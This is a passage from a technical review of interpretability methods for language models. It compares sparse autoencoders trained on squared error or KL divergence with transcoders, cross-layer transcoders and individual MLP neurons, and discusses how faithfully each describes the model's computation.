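½ (‖v − v̂‖² + α KL), where α = ‖v − v̂‖² / KL

with α recomputed for each batch. The two terms then count equally and their total stays on the scale of the original squared error, so the old sparsity penalty still has about the right weight.

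This reduced the increase in the model's loss by 20% to 50%. In Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens for each method, the short fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features and took about half the time. It did worse at 20 active features, where it had not finished converging. At 160, even training on squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training.

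Much of the improvement seems to come from a simple correction. Rank-2 changes to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit. A small extra layer after an unchanged SAE gave about 60%, and adding such a layer to a fine-tuned SAE helped very little. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error learn meaningful features but share an error that is easy to correct. A smaller increase in loss is therefore weaker evidence of better features. However, Karvonen's result does not explain the wasted cluster at layer 10, and Braun and colleagues used an older type of SAE, with a sparsity penalty that biases activations downwards.

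Karvonen also compared fine-tuning on both terms with fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone. The model's loss was virtually the same, but the squared error was much lower with both terms. Including the squared error therefore kept the reconstruction closer to the original vector, which makes it less likely that the model reaches similar predictions through different computations.

Other methods change less of the SAE, or none of it. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a fine-tuning step for Llama 3.2 1B that adds 0.1 times the KL divergence to the squared error and changes only the decoder. Features stay active on the same tokens, and only their contributions to the output change. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and makes small, low-rank changes to the language model's weights. In Karvonen's comparison, this did slightly worse than fine-tuning the SAE,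 even with changes to every layer. The SAE also ends up describing an altered model.

### Losing an independent check

The main argument for leaving the predictions out of training is that a feature's effects on them can then serve as an independent check, as Bricken and colleagues intended. For example, removing their Arabic feature made Arabic tokens less likely, which was evidence that the model used that direction. End-to-end training favors directions that affect the predictions, so finding such effects afterwards is much weaker evidence.

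Testing a feature's effects is useful because a feature can fail the test. For example, testing the cluster at layer 10 would show that the direction it partly encodes hardly matters. End-to-end training mostly prevents such features from forming, which improves the dictionary but makes the test less informative. The test would also miss a feature that bypasses later computation. The feature in the earlier example that writes "school" directly would pass, because it has exactly the effect one would look for.

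Braun and colleagues address a related worry, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it (Goodhart's law). They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for this directly. That is a good reason to want a low KL divergence, but it does not replace the lost evidence, because a low divergence on new text only shows that the SAE has not overfitted to its training text.

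Researchers therefore need to test for properties that the loss does not measure. Karvonen used SAEBench, a set of tests that measure how useful features are for various tasks. In one test, researchers remove features to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute. In another, they try to change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as its language. SAEs trained fully end to end did notably worse on several of the SAEBench tests than the other SAEs in the comparison, even though all the SAEs had similar effects on the model's loss.

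For ReLU SAEs, the short fine-tune improved results on the city test and the accuracy of classifiers limited to a single feature, but it made the irrelevant attribute harder to remove. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Attribute removal improved, but results on the city test got worse.

These results show that dictionaries can differ even when they lead to similar predictions, but they do not show which dictionary is more faithful to the model. Karvonen notes that the tests give higher scores to features that separate human concepts cleanly, whereas the model's representations may be more entangled. End-to-end training also processes tokens in their original order, so each batch contains many related examples, and he suspects this may have harmed the features. Fine-tuning with batches 16 times as large made little difference, but he did not try larger batches in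 full end-to-end training.

Training with squared error first and then fine-tuning with the KL divergence still allows the check that Bricken and colleagues wanted. One can test the features' effects between the two stages, before the KL divergence has influenced them. If fine-tuning changes only the decoder, any description of the texts that activate a feature also remains valid.

### Weighting errors with gradients

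A cheaper approach estimates the effect of an error instead of running the later layers on each reconstruction. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to v at one token. A small error e changes the logits by about J e, and the second-order form of the KL divergence then gives

KL ≈ ½ eᵀ G e, where G = Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J

and p holds the original probabilities. G plays the same role as W_outᵀ W_out does for the update, but it takes the later layers into account and differs from token to token.

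*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested this approximation by switching off single SAE features at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. Over 303 cases, the predicted and measured divergences had a rank correlation of 0.997. The size of the feature's activation alone had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the measured divergence, so a large part of the ranking is easy to predict. The test is also weak evidence about how well the approximation works for a whole reconstruction, whose error can be too large for a second-order formula.

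Gradient weights do not prevent an SAE from producing the same logits through a different direction, either. In the "primary" example, removing the original direction lowers the logit of "school" by 2 and adding the substitute raises it by 2. These changes cancel in J e, so the weighted error is zero.

Gradients can also help decide which features to keep. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary SAEs neglect features with small activations that strongly affect the output. Suppose one feature has an activation of 5 and changes the loss by 0.01 per unit, while another has an activation of 1 and changes the loss by 1 per unit. An ordinary TopK rule with k = 1 keeps the first, although its total effect is 20 times smaller. Gradient SAEs, which the paper introduces, use gradients when choosing the k features. Olmo and colleagues report that the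 reconstructions preserve the model's performance better at a given sparsity, and they find evidence that the features are on average more effective for steering.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) weights errors by how well newly fitted linear readouts can recover information from the reconstruction. Its guarantees do not extend to the model's own later layers, which cannot be refitted and may be unable to use what the reconstruction preserves. The method is therefore better suited to finding out what information a vector contains than to finding out what the model does with it.

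### End-to-end training on an MLP block

Applying the end-to-end loss to the neuron activations h removes the penalty for errors in the null space of W_out. In the three-neuron block used earlier, the true activations (2, 2, 1) and the wrong activations (1, 1, 2) both write (3, 3) to the stream. If the SAE uses a single feature with a column of length one, that feature needs an activation of 3 to reconstruct the true pattern but only about 2.45 for the wrong one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the wrong pattern, and the reconstruction would make neuron 3 twice as active as it is. This hardly matters for the contribution question, because the update is the same, but it is a serious fault for the neuron question. Adding the squared error on h to the loss would reduce it.

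A one-layer model has no later blocks to reroute through, so the objection about different routes mostly reduces to this freedom to reconstruct h inaccurately. In a deep model, both problems can occur together.

Shrinkage should be less of a problem for the update m than it was for the residual stream. The rest of the stream keeps its size, so normalisation cannot undo the shrinkage, and a shrunken update has a smaller effect. But a single block may have too little influence on the predictions to train a good dictionary. Deleting the update at layer 13 of Gemma-7B hardly raised the loss, so if an SAE were trained there on the KL divergence, any one feature would do little to reduce it, and even a modest sparsity penalty could switch most features off. Features that matter only in rare contexts would be especially likely to disappear.

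Training replacements for many blocks together creates more ways to lower the loss. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a transcoder to every MLP layer of a base model and trains them all together so that the resulting model imitates a reasoning model. An early transcoder could then write information that only a later transcoder can use. To discourage this, the method adds a "bridging loss" to the KL divergence and the error in the hidden states. For this loss, the method feeds activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other and measures the KL divergence of the result. The bridging loss doesn't discourage the transcoders from computing the output in a different way that also works with the original layers.

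*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports that, in a small four-layer language model, end-to-end methods were less robust than the paper's own method when the evaluation procedure differed from the one used in training. That method splits the weight matrices into simple parts and marks a few as necessary for each input. It then trains the parts so that the predictions hold up when any combination of the remaining parts is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. A dictionary that depends on the exact conditions of its training may have learned to preserve the predictions under those conditions without capturing how the model makes them.

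## Reconstructing the update from the block's input: transcoders

An SAE trained on the update m describes what an MLP block wrote, but not how the block's input x led to it. A transcoder also reconstructs m, but from x, so each of its features has a row of weights that determines which inputs activate it. This supplies one missing part of an answer to the contribution question, provided that the transcoder computes m in roughly the same way as the block.

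### Fixed links between features

A transcoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec f + b_dec

and training pushes TC(x) towards m while keeping most of f at zero. This is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, but a wider one with few active units. Two groups developed the method in 2024, after other researchers had suggested it without exploring it in detail: Dunefsky and colleagues, and Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Both wanted to trace circuits, meaning sets of connected features that together produce some behaviour, through MLP blocks.

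Take a feature in an early transcoder with decoder column d, and a feature in a later transcoder with encoder row w. At activation f, the early feature adds f d to the residual stream. The later feature takes a weighted sum of the stream at the same token, so the early one contributes

f (w · d)

to that sum, if we hold the scale of the normalisation fixed. Only f depends on the text. The dot product w · d depends on the weights alone, so one can compute this link once and use it for every input.

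Suppose the stream has three dimensions, and a later feature for surnames has the encoder row (1, 0, −1) and a bias of −0.4. Three earlier features write to the stream:

| Earlier feature | Decoder column | Link to the surname feature |
|---|---|---|
| Polish surnames | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 |
| English surnames | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.6 |
| Street names | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 |

If the Polish feature has an activation of 2 and the others are off, the surname feature's activation is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. If the street feature is also active, at 1.5, it subtracts 1.2 and the surname feature turns off. Without testing any English surnames, we can predict from the same links that one will also activate the feature.

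An SAE on m has no such links to earlier features, because the MLP's neurons lie in between. Say the encoder row of an SAE feature, after multiplication by W_out, gives weight 1 to one neuron and −1 to another. An earlier feature of strength t reaches both neurons with weight 1, and the second neuron has a bias of −2. The SAE feature then receives

ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 2)

A common way to measure the earlier feature's contribution is to multiply its strength by the slope of this function. At t = 1 the slope is 1, so the contribution is 1. At t = 3 the slope is 0, so the contribution is 0, even though the SAE feature receives 2. With thousands of neurons, other features in the text also change which neurons are active, and so change the slope. Averaging over many texts gives a result that no longer describes any particular text.

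A transcoder also has a ReLU, but Ge and colleagues argue that its nonlinearity is acceptable when the MLP's is not, because sparsity gives the transcoder's hidden units interpretable meanings. Its ReLUs determine whether recognisable features are active, while the MLP's ReLUs act on neurons that mix many meanings. This argument holds only to the extent that the features are interpretable. Also, a link between two features doesn't by itself determine whether the later one will be active, since that depends on the sum over all its inputs. But with a few dozen active features, one can inspect the whole sum.

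The links also cover only direct effects. An attention head can carry a feature to a later token, and this step is linear too for a fixed attention pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention pattern as given, so their analysis leaves out how that pattern is computed. Ge and colleagues trace each attention score separately to pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens.

### Circuits found this way

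Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by working out what a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small responds to without seeing the text that activates it. They traced the feature's inputs on examples they knew only by number. To interpret the earliest features, they multiplied encoder rows by the token embeddings, which gives each token's direct effect on a feature. The tokens with the largest effect on one of these features were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The circuit led back to features for semicolons at the current token, and for an opening bracket, a surname and a year at earlier tokens. The team guessed that the original feature responds to semicolons in citations with several references, and the examples that activate it most strongly confirmed this.

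They also returned to a known circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In one late MLP block, they kept only the transcoder features that varied most over 100 such prompts, and compared this with keeping only the neurons that varied most. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder preserved the behaviour better. Adding the 24th feature, which raises the logits of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. A few features recovered most of the original behaviour, but the transcoder never recovered all of it.

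Ge and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature in the first MLP block activates it and a closing-bracket feature there suppresses it, both mostly through a single attention head. Such circuits describe the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. Even if they are easy to believe because they fit the text, how well they describe the original model depends on the transcoders' errors.

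### Transcoders and SAEs on ordinary models

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE on m, but Dunefsky and colleagues found that its error was no larger and its features were no less interpretable. They trained both on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and measured how much each raised the model's loss at different levels of sparsity. The transcoders did as well or better in all three models, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. However, the team tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same one for the SAEs, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

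They rated the interpretability of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to one token regardless of context. But the SAE was trained on the block's *input*, so the ratings aren't evidence about SAEs trained on m.

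Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made the comparison with automated interpretability scores. Transcoder features scored higher than SAE features from the same model and data. The paper also introduces skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the input to the output:

TC(x) = W_dec f + W_skip x + b_dec

Skip transcoders improved the trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions. They lowered the reconstruction error without making the features harder to interpret.

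The extra map helps because it can handle linear parts of the update without using any features. If a block always shrinks one direction of the stream by 10%, an ordinary transcoder needs two features, one for each sign of the input, and one of them is active on almost every token. W_skip can shrink that direction with no active features. But it is a dense matrix, with about 590,000 weights for a stream of 768 dimensions, and L0 does not count its contribution. So at equal L0, a skip transcoder explains some of the update with a matrix that nobody has split into features.

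The skip map preserves the links between features. An earlier feature can also affect a later one through this map, with the fixed weight w · (W_skip d). But a complete description of the block has to include W_skip as well as the features, just as it has to include the linear map that residualized SAEs subtract.

### A test with known neurons

Comparisons on ordinary models have a common weakness, which is that nobody knows the true features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this by training a language model whose MLP blocks already have the structure that sparse dictionaries assume. The model has five layers and a stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active keep their values:

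m = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Every update is therefore a sum of at most 8 columns of V_out with positive weights. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. When GPT-4o-mini described a neuron and then used the description to pick out the texts that activate that neuron, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with a similar loss and 50% for guessing.

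The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the update of the third layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 of them active. They then found the learned output direction closest to each neuron's true output vector, and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder had a normalised error of 0.010 and an average similarity of 0.709. The SAE had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. They also repeated the comparison with other kinds of sparsity, using three random seeds for each:

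| Sparsity rule | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Similarity, transcoder | Similarity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 on average | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number of active features varies between tokens. A Matryoshka dictionary is trained so that each of several nested subsets of its features reconstructs the target.

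The updates here were exactly sparse sums of fixed directions, the SAE had the right number of features, and it could have learned a decoder equal to V_out. Its odd features therefore can't be explained by activations that lack this structure or by a dictionary of the wrong size, as they might be on an ordinary model. The directions it learned had an average similarity of 0.465 to the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 62°. That is better than chance, since the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24, but it is poor given that the SAE leaves less than 4% of its target unexplained. A low reconstruction error is thus weak evidence that an SAE has found the parts that the model uses.

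Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to the training objective. An SAE can lower its error by using directions that are geometrically convenient but unrelated to the mechanism, while a transcoder must reproduce the block's behaviour over all its inputs.

Part of the failure probably also comes from the SAE's simple encoder rather than from the choice of m as the target. The encoder has to identify the 8 active neurons from their summed output alone, using one matrix and a TopK step. For example, assume that the output vectors have length one and random directions, and that the encoder uses those same directions. If seven neurons were active at 1 and an eighth at 0.3, roughly 300 inactive neurons would appear more active than the eighth, because their directions overlap by chance with those of the other seven. The transcoder avoids this problem by reading x, from which one matrix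 and a TopK step can determine the active neurons. Testing whether a stronger sparse solver can recover the active neurons from m, given the true V_out, would help separate the effect of the encoder from that of the target.

With 8 active features, the transcoder had exactly the same form as the block and could in principle have copied it perfectly. It lost this advantage under the other sparsity rules but still did better in every comparison. However, in all of these comparisons the block selected its neurons by a sparse, linear reading of x, which suits a transcoder well. An ordinary MLP has many active neurons on each token and may not contain any simple sparse mechanism to recover.

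The neurons of a TinyStories model respond to things like loud noises, the lesson at the end of a story or the word "who" after a character's introduction. Korznikov and colleagues say a model this small cannot represent features for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies, so the test does not cover them. Another limit is that the right dictionary size for an ordinary model is unknown.

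The team did make a dense copy of the block by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. A typical neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Training an SAE and a transcoder on this copy, then checking whether either recovers the original sparse neurons, would test them under conditions much closer to those in ordinary models.

### Same outputs, different mechanism

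The transcoder reproduced the sparse block's output to within 1%, but its output directions were on average about 45° from the true ones. Its encoder rows matched the neurons' input weights even less well, with a similarity of 0.564. So even in favourable conditions, a transcoder can imitate a block closely without having the same parts. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. A transcoder describes a computation, and it can match the block's outputs on ordinary text by a different computation that gives different results on other inputs. Because an SAE describes only what a vector contains, a poor choice of features makes its description awkward but not false.

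His example, from an informal note that he asks readers to treat with low confidence, is a block that computes the absolute value of each input. Two neurons per input are enough:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then trained one on data in which 5% of the inputs were copies of a single point p, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else. This transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to p and writes p. The block treats p like any other input, so the transcoder learned this feature by memorising p, which the block had not done.

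Sparsity explains why. The ordinary solution needs three active features for p, while the memorised one needs only one. With weights of 1 and a bias of −2, for instance, the new feature would compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and write the result to all three outputs. At p this gives exactly the right answer, and the feature stays off when only one or two of the inputs are 1. The transcoder's ordinary features for these inputs change so that they are inactive on p. Olah found that memorisation depends on the product of two things, how often the point repeats and how strongly training rewards sparsity. Web text contains plenty of repeated passages, so the same incentive exists for transcoders of language models.

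The two mechanisms give the same output at p, but their outputs change differently when the input changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the block raises only the first output, whereas the memorised feature raises all three. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. For the first three coordinates at p, the block's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's Jacobian is all ones.

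Olah also points out a limit on how far a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's. The transcoder has to predict its own layer's true update after a single nonlinearity, which leaves little room for a long alternative computation. A chain of transcoders has to match the model at every layer, and by analogy, two sorting programs whose memory matches after every step are probably running the same algorithm.

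### Features that write to several layers

Cross-layer transcoders relax this limit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use one to build a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model. Each feature reads the input of one block, but can write to the updates of that block and all later ones. If f⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the features that read layer k, the prediction for the update at layer l is

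m̂⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ W_dec⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ f⁽ᵏ⁾, summed over all k ≤ l

Training minimises the total squared error over all layers, together with some constraint on sparsity.

This design addresses cross-layer superposition, where several blocks each write part of the same feature. Separate transcoders need one feature per block to represent it, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature with several decoder columns. This makes circuits smaller but the dictionary much larger. A 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices instead of 36.

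Accurate reconstruction is still difficult. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 features per layer. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers. It left 27.1% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 27.6% for a version that keeps exactly 10 features in every layer. An earlier method based on JumpReLU left 32.2% unexplained with 452 active features. The error varied widely between layers. With 10 features in each layer, it was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

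When the number of features per layer was not fixed, the new method assigned between 12 and 14 features to most of layers 10 to 22, but only 0.9 to the last layer. Features in earlier layers already reconstruct part of the last layers' output, so the last layers need few of their own. Zhuo and colleagues also report more complete circuits, meaning that more of the influence in a circuit passes through features and less through reconstruction errors. This is useful, but a circuit can be complete in this sense and still reach the right outputs by the wrong steps.

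### Skipped steps

A feature that writes directly to a later layer may bypass a computation that the model performs in between. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate this in a small model whose circuit they know because they built it. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. Two MLP layers do this in two steps. The first has four neurons:

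e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed both updates perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it never used a feature in the second layer. It learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer from that layer. Anyone reading its circuit would conclude that the second layer computes nothing from the first layer's results, although removing that connection breaks the original model.

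The two mechanisms can also give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. A lookup feature for one of the four combinations could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), with similar features for the other three. Together they match i on all 16 possible inputs. But if a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are 1, then e is 2 and i is 1 in the original model, while all four lookup features are off and the predicted answer is 0.

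Training favors the lookup table because extra decoder columns add little or nothing to the measure of sparsity. A TopK rule counts active features, regardless of how many layers each one writes to. Penalties that depend on decoder length usually join a feature's columns into one vector and use its length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2, whereas four separate features with the same activation would have a combined length of 4.

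This is harder to establish in real language models because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders had far more active features in the first layer than in later ones, often over three times as many. Separate transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. Their method gave the third layer 13.8 features, more than its low error would suggest, but it gave layer 16 the most.

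Lange and colleagues also compared circuits in Gemma 2 2B for a memorised text, the MIT software licence, where the model predicts "sell" after a list of verbs such as "publish" and "distribute". With separate transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs. The second group also responds to lists of verbs in other texts, and suppressing it changes the prediction to "selling". This circuit describes general grammar with a memorised correction. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the second group, and its circuit led almost directly from the earliest layers to the answer, which describes pure memorisation.

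The effect of suppressing the verb features is good evidence that the model uses something like them. But the two sets of transcoders came from different training projects, so other training differences could have contributed to the disagreement. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be correct, in which case the separate transcoders show a step that the model doesn't perform.

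### Proposed remedies

For a transcoder of a single layer, Olah proposes adding a penalty for differences between its Jacobian and the block's:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example with three inputs, the two matrices differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6 even though the outputs at p are identical. Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take too much computation, but one can estimate the penalty by multiplying both matrices by a random vector and comparing the results. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though some ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

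Relying on this penalty has two problems. First, training can satisfy it with features that have large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian a lot but are barely active. Second, an exact match may not be desirable in a model with superposition. If a feature occupies ten neurons that also help to represent other things, activating it also makes the block slightly sensitive to those other things, and a transcoder should arguably omit this side effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since used Jacobians to test finished transcoders, many of whose features copy single neurons.

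For cross-layer transcoders, one direct remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder columns instead of joining the columns and taking the length of the result. The feature that writes to four layers would then have a penalty of 4, the same as four separate features. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers, so the penalty may not be the whole problem. A TopK rule has no such penalty, so one would have to limit the number of layers that a feature writes to.

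Allowing each feature to write to only five layers, including its own, would also reduce the number of decoder matrices in a 36-layer model from 666 to 170. A feature could still skip a step within those five layers, but it could not jump from the first layer to the last. However, a feature spread over more than five layers would again appear as several features. Another option is to reward features for tracking the activity of the block's own neurons, which would bring h back into the training of a dictionary whose target is m.

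Even with these changes, a circuit still needs to be tested on the original model. When a cross-layer transcoder attributes a late update to an early feature, one can test the link by blocking the intermediate layers from passing on what they compute from that feature. The direct link is plausible if the late block still writes the same update. Otherwise, the update depended on a step that the circuit leaves out.

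## Neurons used directly, without a learned dictionary

Even without a learned dictionary, the update is a sum over neurons, m = Σ hᵢ wᵢ, where hᵢ is neuron i's activation and wᵢ is its column of W_out. The case for a dictionary is that this sum has thousands of terms and that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Two papers from 2026 found that a small share of the terms often accounts for most of the update's effect, and that transcoders, which are trained without access to h, still learn many of the same neurons.

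### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. They estimated how much each unit affects the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-scoring units, and fixed all the others at their average values.

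Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that remains after this. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit fixed and 3.6 with only the circuit working, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but with the circuit fixed and everything else working, so a good circuit scores close to 0.

The circuit units could be neuron activations, coordinates of the MLP update, attention output or residual stream, or features of SAEs trained on any of those three vectors. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP update coordinates at similar faithfulness, even though each MLP block in this model has more neurons (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096). The factor was also about 100 in Gemma 2 2B.

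Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did, but part of this gap came from the scoring method, integrated gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averages the slope of the output across these steps. It takes several backward passes (ten in these experiments) and can be noisy in deep models.

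The alternative, RelP, needs one backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. For instance, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLP is SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z). At z = −1.28 its output is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would attribute nothing to the input. RelP treats the factor sigmoid(z), here 0.22, as a constant, and so attributes the full −0.28 to the input. It also treats attention patterns and the scale factor in each normalisation layer as constants.

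Gated neurons need one more rule, because their activation is a product of two quantities that both depend on x. If the two factors are 3 and 2, each factor's slope is the other factor, so multiplying each by its slope and adding gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the actual product. RelP halves the gradient to correct this. The linear steps are only used to choose the units, and the circuit is tested on the original model.

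With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap to SAEs on the MLP update closed. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a single unit containing everything the dictionary had missed at that point. However, none of the SAEs reconstructed h, so the experiment does not show whether a dictionary for the activations would have given smaller circuits than the neurons.

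### Coordinates of the update are not a dictionary for it

The factor of 100 applies to the raw coordinates of m, the 4,096 numbers in the vector, so it is not a strong argument against m as a target. Nothing in the architecture gives an individual coordinate a meaning, and a dictionary trained on m learns its own directions, which can point anywhere in that space. In the same experiments, SAEs on m gave circuits about as small as those made of neurons.

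Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better than update coordinates because activations have a privileged basis. Suppose a single neuron detects plural subjects and its column in W_out is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates. Keeping its contribution takes one unit in the activations h, but keeping half of it takes 2,048 coordinates in the update m. The gap is smaller in real circuits because one coordinate can carry contributions from many neurons.

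The distribution of scores fits this explanation. Activation scores were more spread out and had more extreme values, so the top few units had a larger total effect. The highest-scoring update coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the top neurons were more evenly distributed across the model. But the explanation is still a hypothesis. A more direct test would be to rotate the activations at random and trace circuits in the new coordinates. If the neuron basis is the cause, the circuits should become much larger.

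### Whether small circuits are understandable

A circuit of 200 neurons still has to be interpreted. Some neurons in the agreement circuits have suitable roles, such as one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others mix roles. One in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, though less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can".

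In a second case study, the same team asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons, and the team selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched groups that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Across 50 such questions, one neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence about the 23 neurons, but the analysis leaves out the other 234, which also scored highly. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

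It is also uncertain how far such a circuit describes a whole task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced a separate neuron circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, using the top 10% of neurons, for six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of about 4% of each circuit, compared with roughly 80% to 90% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

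Ten per cent of the neurons is at least 22,000, far more than the 200 in the agreement circuits, and the ranking of the weaker ones could easily change between examples. The agreement sentences also follow fixed templates, so the same neurons are more likely to matter each time. Still, Li and Subramani found much less reuse of neurons than of larger components at every circuit size they tried. Removing the few neurons that did recur typically hurt performance on their own task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did.

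A learned dictionary did not solve this problem in Gemma 2 2B, where circuits of SAE features were about as specific to their task as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

### Matching a transcoder feature to a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of transcoder features with those of the neurons in the same block and found that many features are close to single neurons. If neurons were poor units, we would expect a transcoder to replace them with something else.

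The comparison requires an input direction for each neuron, and a gated neuron reads x in two directions, W_gate and W_up. When g is large and positive, the activation is roughly g u, and its gradient with respect to x is

u W_gate + g W_up

where W_gate and W_up stand for this neuron's rows. If g and u are both 2, the gradient points along W_up + W_gate. If g is 2 and u is −2, it points along W_up − W_gate. The neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations therefore respond to two different directions, and the paper treats them as two separate units with opposite output directions.

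A feature counts as a neuron feature if cosine similarity is above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the test) both between its encoder row and one of these input directions and between its decoder column and the same neuron's output column. Chance cannot explain such matches, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, the closest of 20,480 random directions to a given direction would have a similarity of only about 0.08.

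Both conditions are necessary. In a sample of features chosen only for a close decoder match, the neuron's activation usually predicted very well when the feature would be active, but in 29% of cases it was a poor predictor. Features that also had a close encoder match were much more predictable. Even these features are not exact copies of their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the contexts where the neuron was active.

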